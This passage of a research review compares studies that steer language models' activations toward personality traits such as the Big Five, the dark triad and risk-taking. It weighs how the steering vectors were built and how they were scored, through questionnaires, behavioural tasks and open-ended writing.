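Φ = mean(score when steered towards + 6 − score when steered away)

The maximum Φ is 10. A model that ignored the steering would score the same in both directions and get Φ = 6, so the baseline is 6.

| Model | Prompt | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 8.6 |
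| Gemma-3-4B | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.0 | 7.5 |

The vector scored higher than the prompt on 11 of 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. It scored lower on the two Gemma models in the table. On the smallest Gemma, it produced only one valid score in the sweeps, so Blas and colleagues left that model out. The percentages make the differences look small because the scores include 6 points that a model gets even when steering has no effect. After subtracting those points, the vector's effect is nearly twice the prompt's on OLMo-3.1-32B (2.5 against 1.3) and half the prompt's on Gemma-3-27B (1.5 against 3.0).

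This result reverses an earlier one from *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 study Blas and Ferrara worked on, in which the same prompting method beat mean-difference vectors. Blas and Ferrara attribute the change to the calibrated unit and the longer sweep. That is plausible, since a vector at a tenth of its best strength would do worse than most prompts.

But the search also gave the vector an advantage. Blas and colleagues chose a layer and a strength separately for each trait and direction, ten settings per model, using the same SJTs as in the final comparison. The prompt was a fixed text that they did not tune. Picking the best of many settings on a test tends to overstate how well that setting would do on new questions. The change of scorer reduces this problem, because the settings that scored best with the classifier might not score best with GPT-5.1. A fairer comparison would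 choose the vector's settings and the best of several prompts on one set of SJTs, then compare them on another.

Blas and colleagues also applied the vector, at its best settings, together with the personality prompt. On all 13 remaining models, the combination outperformed the prompt alone by 5.6% to 21.9% and the vector alone by 3.3% to 26.7%. On Gemma-3-27B, where the vector did worst, the combination reached 9.5. This suggests that the vector can add to a prompt's effect even where it is the weaker method. However, the vector may only push further in the same direction as the prompt, in which case a more forceful prompt might work as well.

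Steering strength was fairly easy to control. Between no steering and the best α, a straight line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the target trait's score in 89% of cases, although other traits' scores changed too. Users can also switch vectors in the middle of a reply, which they cannot do with a system prompt. In a demonstration essay about *Finding Nemo*, Blas and colleagues switched to a sadism vector partway through, and the story turned cruel. It recovered after they switched to another vector. These longer texts needed some manual adjustment of α to stay fluent.

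### Descriptions of risk-takers and the model's own choices

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compare contrast sources that differ much more. They built vectors in nine ways and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The paper studies risk-taking, which is neither a Big Five nor a dark-triad trait, but two of the nine vectors come from Big Five profiles.

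There are two behavioural tasks. In the Columbia Card Task, the model learns how many of 32 cards are loss cards and how much it could gain or lose, then states how many it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money until the balloon bursts, and the model states in advance how many times it would pump. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probability of every possible answer and compute the log-odds of a risky one:

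log P(more than half the maximum) − log P(half or less)

They score two inventories in a similar way. From the BFI, they take a profile typical of human risk-takers, with high openness and extraversion and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the second, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things.

Each vector steers the model once towards risk and once away from it, and the difference between the two results is the swing. Eight random vectors serve as controls for how much swing an arbitrary vector produces. Kocielnik and colleagues divide every swing by the standard deviation of the control swings (the control SD) and count a swing as an effect only if it exceeds about 3.5 control SDs in the intended direction. The table gives median swings in control SDs.

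| Source of the vector | High-risk side of the contrast | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | Card or balloon tasks on which the model takes more risk | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | A person who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | A person who is imaginative, outgoing, careless, cold and calm | 0.4 | 8.9 |

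Vectors from the last two sources had no detectable effect on behaviour in any of 40 tests, but they changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and barely changed self-report.

Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles are persona-instructed contrasts, in the terms used for the other studies. Most of them use an "Act as if you're" prompt describing a certain kind of person and record activations while the model reads neutral text. One, Risk-Persona, follows the persona-vector pipeline of Chen and colleagues. The model writes 120 replies as someone "risk-seeking and bold" and 120 as someone cautious. None of the nine methods uses answers to an inventory, though one takes its descriptions from the domains of DOSPERT.

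Vectors made from task instructions seem to affect both behaviour and self-report. However, the instructions mention turning over many or few cards, so these vectors could contain a preference for large numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues made twelve directions for such shortcuts, covering task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed them from the vectors. After this, 32% of the behavioural effect remained for the task-instruction vectors, compared with 74% for vectors made from the model's own choices.

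### Reading the ratio of behaviour to self-report

Kocielnik and colleagues also divide the behavioural swing by the self-report swing, both in raw log-odds. The ratio is 13.5 for own choices and 0.06 for risk dispositions and Big Five profiles.

For example, if a vector with a ratio of 13.5 changes the inventory log-odds by 0.1, it changes the task log-odds by 1.35, enough to raise the probability of a risky choice from 50% to 79%. If a vector with a ratio of 0.06 changes the inventory log-odds by 1, it changes the task log-odds by 0.06, which would raise that probability from 50% to only 51.5%.

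A ratio of 1 has no special meaning, because a point on a card game is not equivalent to a point on an inventory. The BFI score is also larger because it sums five traits. The important comparison is between the two ratios, which differ by a factor of more than 200. The 13.5 is imprecise because its denominator, the self-report swing, is no larger than the swing random directions produce. In control SDs, the ratio is 24.8 for own choices and 0.05 to 0.11 for the other two sources, so the difference does not depend on the unit.

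Weak steering does not explain the missing behavioural effect of the personality descriptions. When Kocielnik and colleagues steered with four of these five vectors at eight times the standard strength, the average effect on behaviour stayed between 0 and 1.3 control SDs. They did not test Risk-Persona this way, so the standard persona vector might still have a larger effect at higher strength.

The way the vectors were recorded does not seem to explain the difference either. Giving the model the same descriptions and instructions as system prompts, without vectors, produced a similar ranking of methods by how much they affected behaviour relative to self-report (a rank correlation of 0.62). The descriptions again changed mostly self-report. Han and colleagues had found the same pattern when they prompted models to be agreeable.

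### Whether "own choices" is a natural contrast

The own-choice vectors meet the basic definition of a natural contrast, because nobody tells the model to be bold or cautious. In the card task, Kocielnik and colleagues show the model boards that vary in their number of loss cards, their gains and their losses. They rank the boards by how many cards the model expects to turn over and split them into an upper and a lower half. One vector, from 32 boards, is the difference between the average activations for the two halves. The other, from 60 boards, comes from a linear probe trained to separate the halves.

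But the model is choosing on different boards, and even a cautious player would turn over more cards when fewer of them are loss cards. Both vectors may therefore represent how favourable the board is rather than a preference for risk. The twelve shortcut directions do not rule this out because they cover only large numbers and wording. A cleaner natural contrast would sample many answers on the same board and compare the risky ones with the cautious ones.

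The results on the other task fit this suspicion, because a general taste for risk should have carried over from the card game to the balloon task. The card-game vector had only 7% of the effect on the balloon task that the balloon task's own vector had, and the reverse was similar. Seven per cent of 42.1 is about 3 control SDs, which is within the range of random directions.

The natural contrast (the own-choice vectors) changed behaviour far more than the persona-instructed one (Risk-Persona) on the task that supplied the choices, but neither did much on a new task. The experiment is good evidence that descriptions of a risk-taker change a model's self-reports more than its choices, but it does not show that natural contrasts capture a disposition. On the balloon task, the models put only about 4% of their probability on a bare number, so the log-odds describe a small part of what they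 would answer.

Kocielnik and colleagues also combined an own-choice vector with a disposition vector. When both pointed towards risk or both pointed away from it, behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the disposition vector, behaviour and self-report moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Steering could therefore make a model take more risk while describing itself as more careful, so agreement between behaviour and self-report after steering is weak evidence that a single trait lies behind both.

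### Description, dialogue and narration

The third comparison varies the kind of text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studies base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The usual persona instructions would not work because these models do not reliably follow a system prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead describe a character called Alex and let the model continue the text.

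One experiment compared three text formats on OLMo-3-7B for the trait "evil", defined as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. The description format is a question about what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet, the dialogue format is a conversation between Alex and another person, and the narration format is a story that follows Alex through a series of events. For each format, the model wrote continuations for an evil and a harmless Alex. The filtering and subtraction follow the persona-vector pipeline.

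They then used every vector to steer every format. The table shows the rise in the judge's evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unsteered texts scored between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Vector built from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogue | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

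All the effects are statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on narration. The narration vector had the largest effect on dialogue, and the dialogue vector had the smallest. If the vectors mainly captured the format of their source, each should have worked best on its own format. The format of the test made more difference than the format of the source, and dialogue was much easier to steer than narration.

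Small differences within a column mean little because the standard deviations are between 18 and 35 points, there were only 20 test prompts, and the significance tests compare each vector with no steering rather than with the other vectors. The effect was also uneven. An average score near 13 with a standard deviation of 26 suggests that most answers stayed harmless while some became very evil.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the formats bring out different facets of the trait, so vectors with similar average scores may not be interchangeable. All three contrasts are persona-instructed, even though the formats look like natural text, because a description of Alex's character precedes each continuation. The experiment shows that a persona vector for "evil" still works when the format changes, but it does not test what would happen without the persona.

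### Other differences between the vectors

In each study, the vectors could also differ in length, layer, token position or the way the researchers set their strength.

| Study | Vector length | Layer | Tokens read | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blas and colleagues | Distance from midpoint to centroid | Best layer for each vector | Answer word or whole statement | Best fluent result on the test items |
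| Kocielnik and colleagues | Scaled to the spread of activations along the vector | Same middle layers for all | Last prompt token, neutral text or replies | Same standard dose for all |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Scaled to the typical size of an activation | Same layer for all | Generated text | Same coefficient for all |

The comparison of text formats is the best controlled of the three. All its vectors are applied at the same layer with equal strength and come from the same kind of token, so text format is the main remaining difference.

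Blas and colleagues used the same search to find the best layer and strength for each of the six vectors. This is fair, since no source is penalised for having a different best layer. But their two sources differ in token position by design. The Yes/No vector is computed from one word and the self-description vector from a sentence, so the result might reflect how much text a vector needs more than the effect of using a questionnaire. A third vector, built from the last word of each self-description, could help separate these two explanations.

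In the risk-taking study, Kocielnik and colleagues multiply each vector by the standard deviation of the model's activations along it, measured separately for each task and inventory. An own-choice vector follows a direction in which the card boards differ strongly, so this standard deviation is probably larger during the card game than during an inventory. The same nominal dose could therefore steer behaviour more strongly than self-report. This might inflate the 42.1 control SDs, but it cannot explain why the personality descriptions failed to change behaviour even at eight times the dose.

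### No direct test yet for the Big Five or the dark triad

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that compares, on the same model, Big Five or dark-triad vectors built from natural dialogue with those built from persona instructions. Two studies come close.

*Personality Vector* (2025) uses Big5-Chat, a collection of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for the high end and 10,000 for the low end of each Big Five trait. It fine-tunes a separate model on each of these ten sets and then merges the results, so its personality vectors are changes to a model's weights, not directions in its activations. Big5-Chat is also built around the Big Five, so its dialogues would not be a fully natural contrast.

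*FATE-5* (2026) tests how well several methods of Big Five control, including a steering vector, express a personality profile on questionnaires and in conversation. To test the methods in conversation, two agents with random profiles talk for ten turns, and a judge decides which of them shows more of a given trait.

Existing techniques are enough to run the missing experiment. Researchers could ask one model a set of ordinary questions, sort its uninstructed answers by a trait, and collect a second set of answers to the same questions under opposite persona instructions. They would run both sets through the model without the system prompt, average activations over the same tokens, and choose the steering layer and strength using questions left out of the final test. Extraversion would be a good first trait because ordinary answers vary enough in it to be sorted. Uninstructed callous answers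 may be too rare to do this for the dark triad.

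## Steering scored on personality questionnaires

Steering shifts a model's questionnaire answers fairly easily, as the MPI-120 scores of Blas and colleagues suggest, but it is much less clear what such a shift means. Two more studies steer a model and score its questionnaire answers, and a third uses a questionnaire in a way that changes what the score measures.

### A choice between ten statements

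Frising and Balcells tested their regression vectors with a forced choice. They gave Llama 3.3 70B five extraverted statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones, such as "I keep in the background", and required it to pick the five that best fitted its persona. This format rules out agreement bias, because a model that tends to endorse everything still has to leave out half the list.

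The vector from activations averaged over the whole prompt worked best. As α rose, the model replaced introverted statements with extraverted ones and never switched back. These changes came at uneven intervals, so a small increase in α could replace a statement or change nothing. The vector from activations averaged over the response was less reliable, and the one from the last prompt token failed.

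Surprisingly, the failure shows that a direction can detect a trait well and still be useless for changing it. When Frising and Balcells prompted the model with adjectives typical of high or low levels of each trait, the activations separated cleanly along the last-token direction.

Adding a description of an extraverted character to the prompt eliminated the steering effect. A positive α had little room to increase extraversion further, but a negative α also did not make the model choose introverted statements. One likely reason is that Frising and Balcells add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, while the description can still influence every later token. Vectors did strengthen a personality prompt in experiments by Blas and colleagues, but they applied the vector throughout the reply and in the same direction as the prompt.

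The finding that the vectors had limited influence on open-ended writing is less certain, because Frising and Balcells only read the outputs, without a judge or numerical score, and could have missed a small effect. They also suggest that a setting such as customer service might override the vector, as the character description did.

### An inventory turned into scenarios

Feng and colleagues report a much more regular effect with their persona-instructed vectors. They varied α from −1 to 2 and found correlations above 0.9 between α and the score on the 44-item Big Five Inventory for most traits. The exception was the "dependable" vector, whose effect levelled off, probably because the unsteered model already scored close to the maximum for conscientiousness.

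These scores, however, measure open-ended writing rather than self-reports. Feng and colleagues considered the original items unsuitable for language models and had GPT-4o turn each one into a scenario, so the inventory supplied only the topics. To assess carelessness, for example, a scenario might ask how the model would prepare for a job interview the next morning. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the written reply from 1 to 5. Its ratings seem sound, since they had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts on 200 of the replies.

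A high correlation does not establish a straight line either. Feng and colleagues give exact figures for a separate set of questions, scored from 0 to 100. With the "careless" vector, the scores were:

| α | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |

The score jumps 81 points between α = 0 and α = 1, so the change looks more abrupt than gradual, even though the correlation between α and these four scores is 0.93. Someone who wanted a slightly careless model could not assume that half the coefficient would produce half the effect.

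### Matching the answers of real people

Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, instead try to make a model answer as a particular person would, which may mean a moderate level of a trait. Their data include Big Five answers from 307,313 people and Short Dark Triad answers from 18,192, and they chose 300 representative people from each group for testing. Theirs is the main study that steers a model towards the dark triad and scores the result on an inventory.

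Their method, Personality Activation Search (PAS), works on attention heads, the components of each layer that carry information from one token to another. For each person, it proceeds as follows:

1. It presents inventory statements with the question "Do you agree?" and records each head's activations with the answer Yes and with the answer No.
2. It trains a linear probe on each head to separate the two sets, using 60% of the data, and checks the probe's accuracy on the rest.
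3. It keeps the most accurate heads and uses their probe weights as steering directions.
4. It searches for the α between 0 and 10 that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

The contrast resembles Blas and colleagues' Yes/No vector and has the same weakness, because a probe can succeed by detecting the answer word. In their main description of the method, Zhu and colleagues also don't make clear how a person's five-point ratings determine which statements count as Yes or No.

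The score is the average distance between the model's answer and the person's:

error = mean |model's answer − person's answer|

The score runs from 0 to 4 on a five-point scale, and lower is better. For the Big Five, Zhu and colleagues fitted the model to a person's answers on the IPIP-NEO-120 and tested it on the 300-item version. For the dark triad, they fitted it to 18 of the 27 items and held out the other nine, three per trait. The few-shot columns show models that were given examples in the prompt instead of being steered.

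| Trait | Llama-3-8B, PAS | Llama-3-8B, few-shot | GPT-4o, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| Extraversion | 0.86 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Neuroticism | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Openness | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Narcissism | 1.85 | 2.03 | 0.76 |
| Psychopathy | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

PAS beat few-shot prompting of the same model on every trait. It barely beat GPT-4o on the Big Five, where the five errors add up to 4.41 for PAS and 4.42 for GPT-4o. On the dark triad, GPT-4o was far closer to the human answers. Zhu and colleagues' claim that PAS outperforms GPT-4o therefore holds only for the Big Five.

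The errors for narcissism and psychopathy are very large. A model that ignored the person and always chose the midpoint, 3, would have an average error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 if human answers were spread evenly over the scale. Its error would exceed the steered model's 1.85 on narcissism only if more than 85% of the human answers were at the two ends of the scale. The steered model was therefore probably less accurate on narcissism than this baseline. The main comparison does not include the baseline. It also has no unsteered model, so it does not show how far steering moved the answers. GPT-4o's low errors suggest that the task is feasible and that the difficulty lies with the smaller model or the method.

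PAS compares less well with prompting on written answers than on questionnaires. Zhu and colleagues found that PAS matched questionnaire answers on Llama-3-8B clearly better than Jiang and colleagues' personality prompt (P²), with a total error of 8.89 against 12.25. Feng and colleagues compared the same two methods on the same model using PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions per Big Five trait. They summed an LLM judge's ratings for the two ends of each trait, for a maximum of 10. PAS scored 6.93, the prompt 9.43 and their own vectors 9.60. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAS, because PersonalityBench rewards extreme expression and PAS aims for a good match, but questionnaire results were still a poor predictor of results in writing.

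In one experiment that does test behaviour, Zhu and colleagues used PAS to make Llama-3-8B extremely conscientious or extremely unconscientious, then gave it eight sets of reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 74.2% when steered towards conscientiousness, 73.5% without steering and 72.8% when steered away. The differences are small, but the model did better when steered towards conscientiousness than when steered away on all eight sets. The vector may have made the model more careful or changed something simpler, such as the length of its reasoning.

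### How a score can move without the trait

Part of a vector's success may come from overlap between the items used to build it and the items used to test it. Frising and Balcells say that five of their ten forced-choice statements also appear in the IPIP-50, but six of them are in their own list of its items. Their best vector also came from prompts containing the characters' explanations of their IPIP-50 answers. The text used to learn the direction and the statements used to test it were therefore both about parties and keeping in the background. Separate results for the four statements that aren't in the IPIP-50 would show whether the effect extends beyond the overlapping items.

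PAS may also benefit from overlap between the fitting and test items. The IPIP-NEO-120 items come from the 300-item version, so unless Zhu and colleagues removed the shared items, 120 of the 300 test items were already used for fitting. Their split of the Short Dark Triad avoids this problem. But even new items require the same kind of short self-description, so a vector for that style of answer could do well on a test with no repeated items.

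The inventories were probably also in language models' pretraining data, since IPIP publishes its items together with the scoring keys. A model that has learned that "Am the life of the party" is an extraversion item can answer it as an extravert would, and a vector that only activates the concept of extraversion might be enough to produce that answer. Han and colleagues argue that such exposure does not undermine their own study, because training on a questionnaire does not make a model's behaviour match its answers. That argument is a good defence of their negative result, but it does not help a study whose positive result consists of inventory answers.

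*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models' answers changed when questions were paraphrased or the options reordered. Models also tended to agree with statements and to choose socially desirable answers. In Contreras's own data, 25 models' rankings on simple statements were unrelated to their rankings on short multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07.

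A comparison of the same model before and after steering removes some of these problems. If the model always favours the first option, that habit affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A habit that steering itself strengthens does not cancel. To detect one, researchers can repeat the test with the options in reverse order. Suppose steering raises a score by 1.0 with the usual order and lowers it by 0.4 with the reverse order. If t is the change due to the content of the item and p the change due to the position of the options, then

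t + p = 1.0 and t − p = −0.4

so t = 0.3 and p = 0.7. In this invented example, more than two thirds of the apparent personality change is a preference for options near the top of the list. The remaining 0.3 could still be agreement bias, which requires a comparison of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items.

### Self-report and behaviour without steering

Even if a steered model passes all these checks and its self-report has really changed, its behaviour may not have. Three studies that don't use activation steering examine how self-report and behaviour are connected.

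Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona's effects on self-report and behaviour by trying to infer from the results which models had received the persona. In their main analysis, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the persona by about 52 (e^3.95), compared with only 1.03 (e^0.03) for sycophancy, or giving in to the user. One of the three persona wordings did have a statistically significant effect on sycophancy, but it was small. Instructions to show self-control likewise raised self-reported self-control without reliably changing risk-taking in the card game.

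Human personality inventories may suit language models poorly, because some items concern activities models don't do, such as going to parties, and the Big Five may not describe how models differ. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about habits that do vary among models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis produced five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five had high internal consistency.

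To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Because human ratings are noisy, even a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale.

Self-report failed most clearly on guardedness, where its correlation with people's ratings was −0.14, even though those ratings were more reliable on this scale than on any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models the confidence interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

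Contreras also compared self-reports with the ratings of three LLM judges. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. The evidence for this difference is a single test (p = 0.04), uncorrected for the other comparisons, so it needs replication. If the difference holds up, a steering study that uses an LLM judge to confirm its inventory results could find agreement that human ratings would not show.

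These correlations across models show that a model that rates itself as cautious is not necessarily more cautious than other models. Steering compares a model with itself, and self-ratings could track behaviour more closely in that case. For instance, two models might use the rating scale differently, while each still raised its rating whenever it became more cautious. So Contreras's result is a good reason not to read an inventory score as a measurement of behaviour, but it does not rule out that steering changes both.

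### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied this connection within individual models. They point out that broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The correlation is about 0.47 when psychologists instead ask people whether they intend to do a particular thing in a particular setting. This approach comes from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which treats intention as the immediate cause of an action.

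Kocielnik and colleagues wrote such items for four tasks. One item for the card game is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The other tasks test sycophancy, honesty (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and stays consistent) and implicit bias (whether it associates social groups with stereotypes). The researchers tested 11 models, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt. They gave the questionnaire either before the task in the same conversation or in a separate conversation. The table gives the average correlation between self-report and behaviour. It uses the intention items for sycophancy and the card game, and the attitude items for honesty.

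| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three tasks, the overall average in the same conversation was 0.40, which is within the human range. Big Five items in the same position predicted almost nothing. The most predictive trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

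Questionnaires predict behaviour later in the same conversation partly because they influence it. Kocielnik and colleagues used versions that describe opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and models tended to adopt the policy they had just read about. The effect was clearest for sycophancy. A model's self-reports were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but its behaviour in the two arrangements was unrelated (−0.02).

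Behaviour that depends less on the conversation gives more stable results. On the implicit-bias task, models behaved almost identically in both arrangements, with a correlation of 0.98. But when a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it gave more stereotyped answers, so anyone who relied on the self-report would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Kocielnik and colleagues count this reversal as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern.

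Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. This means that self-reports from Llama 3.3 70B, the model Frising and Balcells steered, are sometimes informative. But the correlation depends on items about a specific behaviour, while Frising and Balcells tested their vectors with broad trait statements.

Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models one of 30 character descriptions in both conversations, which might have linked self-report and behaviour by influencing both. The descriptions made self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but no model gained a link between self-report and behaviour that it had lacked before. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

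A steering vector could also act as a common cause of self-report and behaviour if researchers applied it in both the conversation that measures self-report and the one that measures behaviour. It might work better than a character description because it changes the activations directly, although the risk-taking vectors made from personality descriptions changed self-report but not behaviour. In the cleanest inventory test, researchers would ask a steered model about a specific behaviour in one conversation and measure that behaviour in another, with the same vector and strength in both.

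## Steering scored on open-ended writing

Steered models write differently even when nobody asks about their personality. Studies differ on whether a steering vector works better than a personality prompt and on how much the vector damages the text. A higher extraversion score also does not always mean a more sociable reply.

### How the studies tested writing

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors with prompting and fine-tuning. Its personality vectors come from Yes/No answers to statements such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things", so the contrast is questionnaire-based. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) applies Chen and colleagues' persona-vector pipeline to 50 behaviours, including the Big Five and the dark triad. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) uses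 Big5-Chat, whose speakers follow an instruction to be high or low in one trait.

*FATE-5* found its steering vector by giving the model 300 prompts with numerical profiles ("Openness: 75/100") and measuring how the activations varied with each score. None of these four studies uses a natural contrast.

| Study | Models | Writing task | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B | One-sentence replies to TRAIT's SJTs; essays | GPT-4o (1 to 5) for SJTs; a classifier for essays |
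| Bas and Novak | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 prompts per behaviour | GPT-4.1 (0 to 100) |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Five models, 4B to 24B | Interview questions made from the BFI; everyday situations | A GPT model (1 to 5) |
| *FATE-5* | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-13B | Ten-turn conversations | Three LLM judges; 59 people |

### Vectors against prompts

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found prompting stronger than steering vectors overall, but Blas and colleagues later reversed this result by searching longer for the best steering strength. Even in the earlier study, vectors added to a narrow band of middle layers matched or beat the best prompt for extraversion on both SJTs and essays. Fine-tuned models did well on the MPI but poorly on both kinds of writing, so their MPI scores overstated the change.

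For the Big Five, Bas and Novak report an average trait score of 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with a short persona prompt on the same Llama model. This small difference is hard to interpret because they give no unsteered score. Feng and colleagues' unsteered model averaged 93.5 for dependability, so some of the 90.8 may reflect how the model writes without steering.

Bas and Novak also write that, as the steering coefficient varies, personality traits reach lower peak scores than archetypes such as pirates. Yet in their final comparison the archetypes average 67.1, far below the personality traits. Bas and Novak don't say which coefficients they used for that comparison. For the group of behaviours that includes the dark triad, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4, but steering did worse on psychopathy.

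Bhandari and colleagues do report unsteered scores. On Llama-3-8B, the interview answers received these averages:

| Steering | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the trait | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| None | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Away from it | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The model was already agreeable, so steering could raise its agreeableness score by only 0.3 points but could lower it by 2.9. The average gap between high and low steering was 2.64 points. Bhandari and colleagues compare this with a gap of 2.6 for prompting in an earlier study, but that study scored personality differently, so the comparison does not show which method is stronger.

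In *FATE-5*, judges pick which of two agents shows more of a trait, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They also rate how natural the dialogue is, from 0 to 100.

| Model and raters | Trait accuracy (%), vector / prompt | Naturalness, vector / prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LLM judges | 77.3 / 63.7 | 2.6 / 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LLM judges | 74.3 / 65.3 | 7.9 / 54.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B, LLM judges | 80.3 / 51.3 | 21.6 / 39.8 |
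| Llama-3-8B, people | 78.5 / 73.3 | 20.2 / 74.4 |

The vector made traits easier for the LLM judges to recognise on all three models. People read only ten conversations per method, so the five-point difference in their trait accuracy is weak evidence. The difference in naturalness is much larger.

The same vectors did poorly on held-out questionnaires. On Llama-3-8B, intended and measured trait scores correlated at 0.15 when the model had to answer with a single digit and at 0.45 when the question was conversational. By contrast, vectors made from descriptions of risk-takers mainly changed self-report, so questionnaires and tests of open-ended writing can't replace each other.

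*The Steerable Self*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compares three interventions on small Llama models. According to *The Steerable Self*, adding a mean-difference vector at the best layer raised the average judge score by about 25%. That could be a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 or from 4.0 to 5.0, so the percentage alone is a poor guide to the size of the change. Steering with a probe's weights and directional ablation were both unreliable. Ablation subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the trait direction u, where u has length 1:

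h ← h − (h · u)u

Ablation can only reduce that part to zero, which may be why it did so little. Probes have not failed in every study. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered emotions, steering with probes and with mean differences from the same data produced texts that expressed the target emotion 74.5% and 74.6% of the time, respectively.

### What steering costs in fluency

Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found an average relevance of 44.0 with steering and at least 78.6 with prompting. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Public figures such as Marie Curie, for whom steering worked worst, lower these averages, so the loss may be smaller for personality traits alone. As the steering coefficient grew, trait scores rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Answers were therefore already less relevant and coherent at the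 coefficient that gave the strongest trait expression.

The other studies often limit this loss of fluency in advance, which makes their fluency figures look better. In their main experiments, Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded settings with an average fluency below 4 out of 5. In their emotion results, which had no such limit, a strong vector produced the target emotion in 92.4% of texts, compared with 87.3% for the best prompt, but fluency was 2.4 with the vector and 4.6 with the prompt.

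Bhandari and colleagues looked for the highest coefficient that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above, although eight of their 50 average scores under steering fall slightly below that. Steering often reduced fluency only a little. For example, steering Llama-3-8B towards extraversion lowered it from 5.0 to 4.9.

The naturalness score of 2.6 in *FATE-5* is far worse. It corresponds to an average of 1.1 on the original five-point scale, so nearly every conversation received the lowest rating. *FATE-5* excluded settings that produced degenerate text, but evidently not enough of them. The result shows that a badly tuned vector can ruin a conversation, but it doesn't show that every vector strong enough to express a trait will.

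### Why the results conflict

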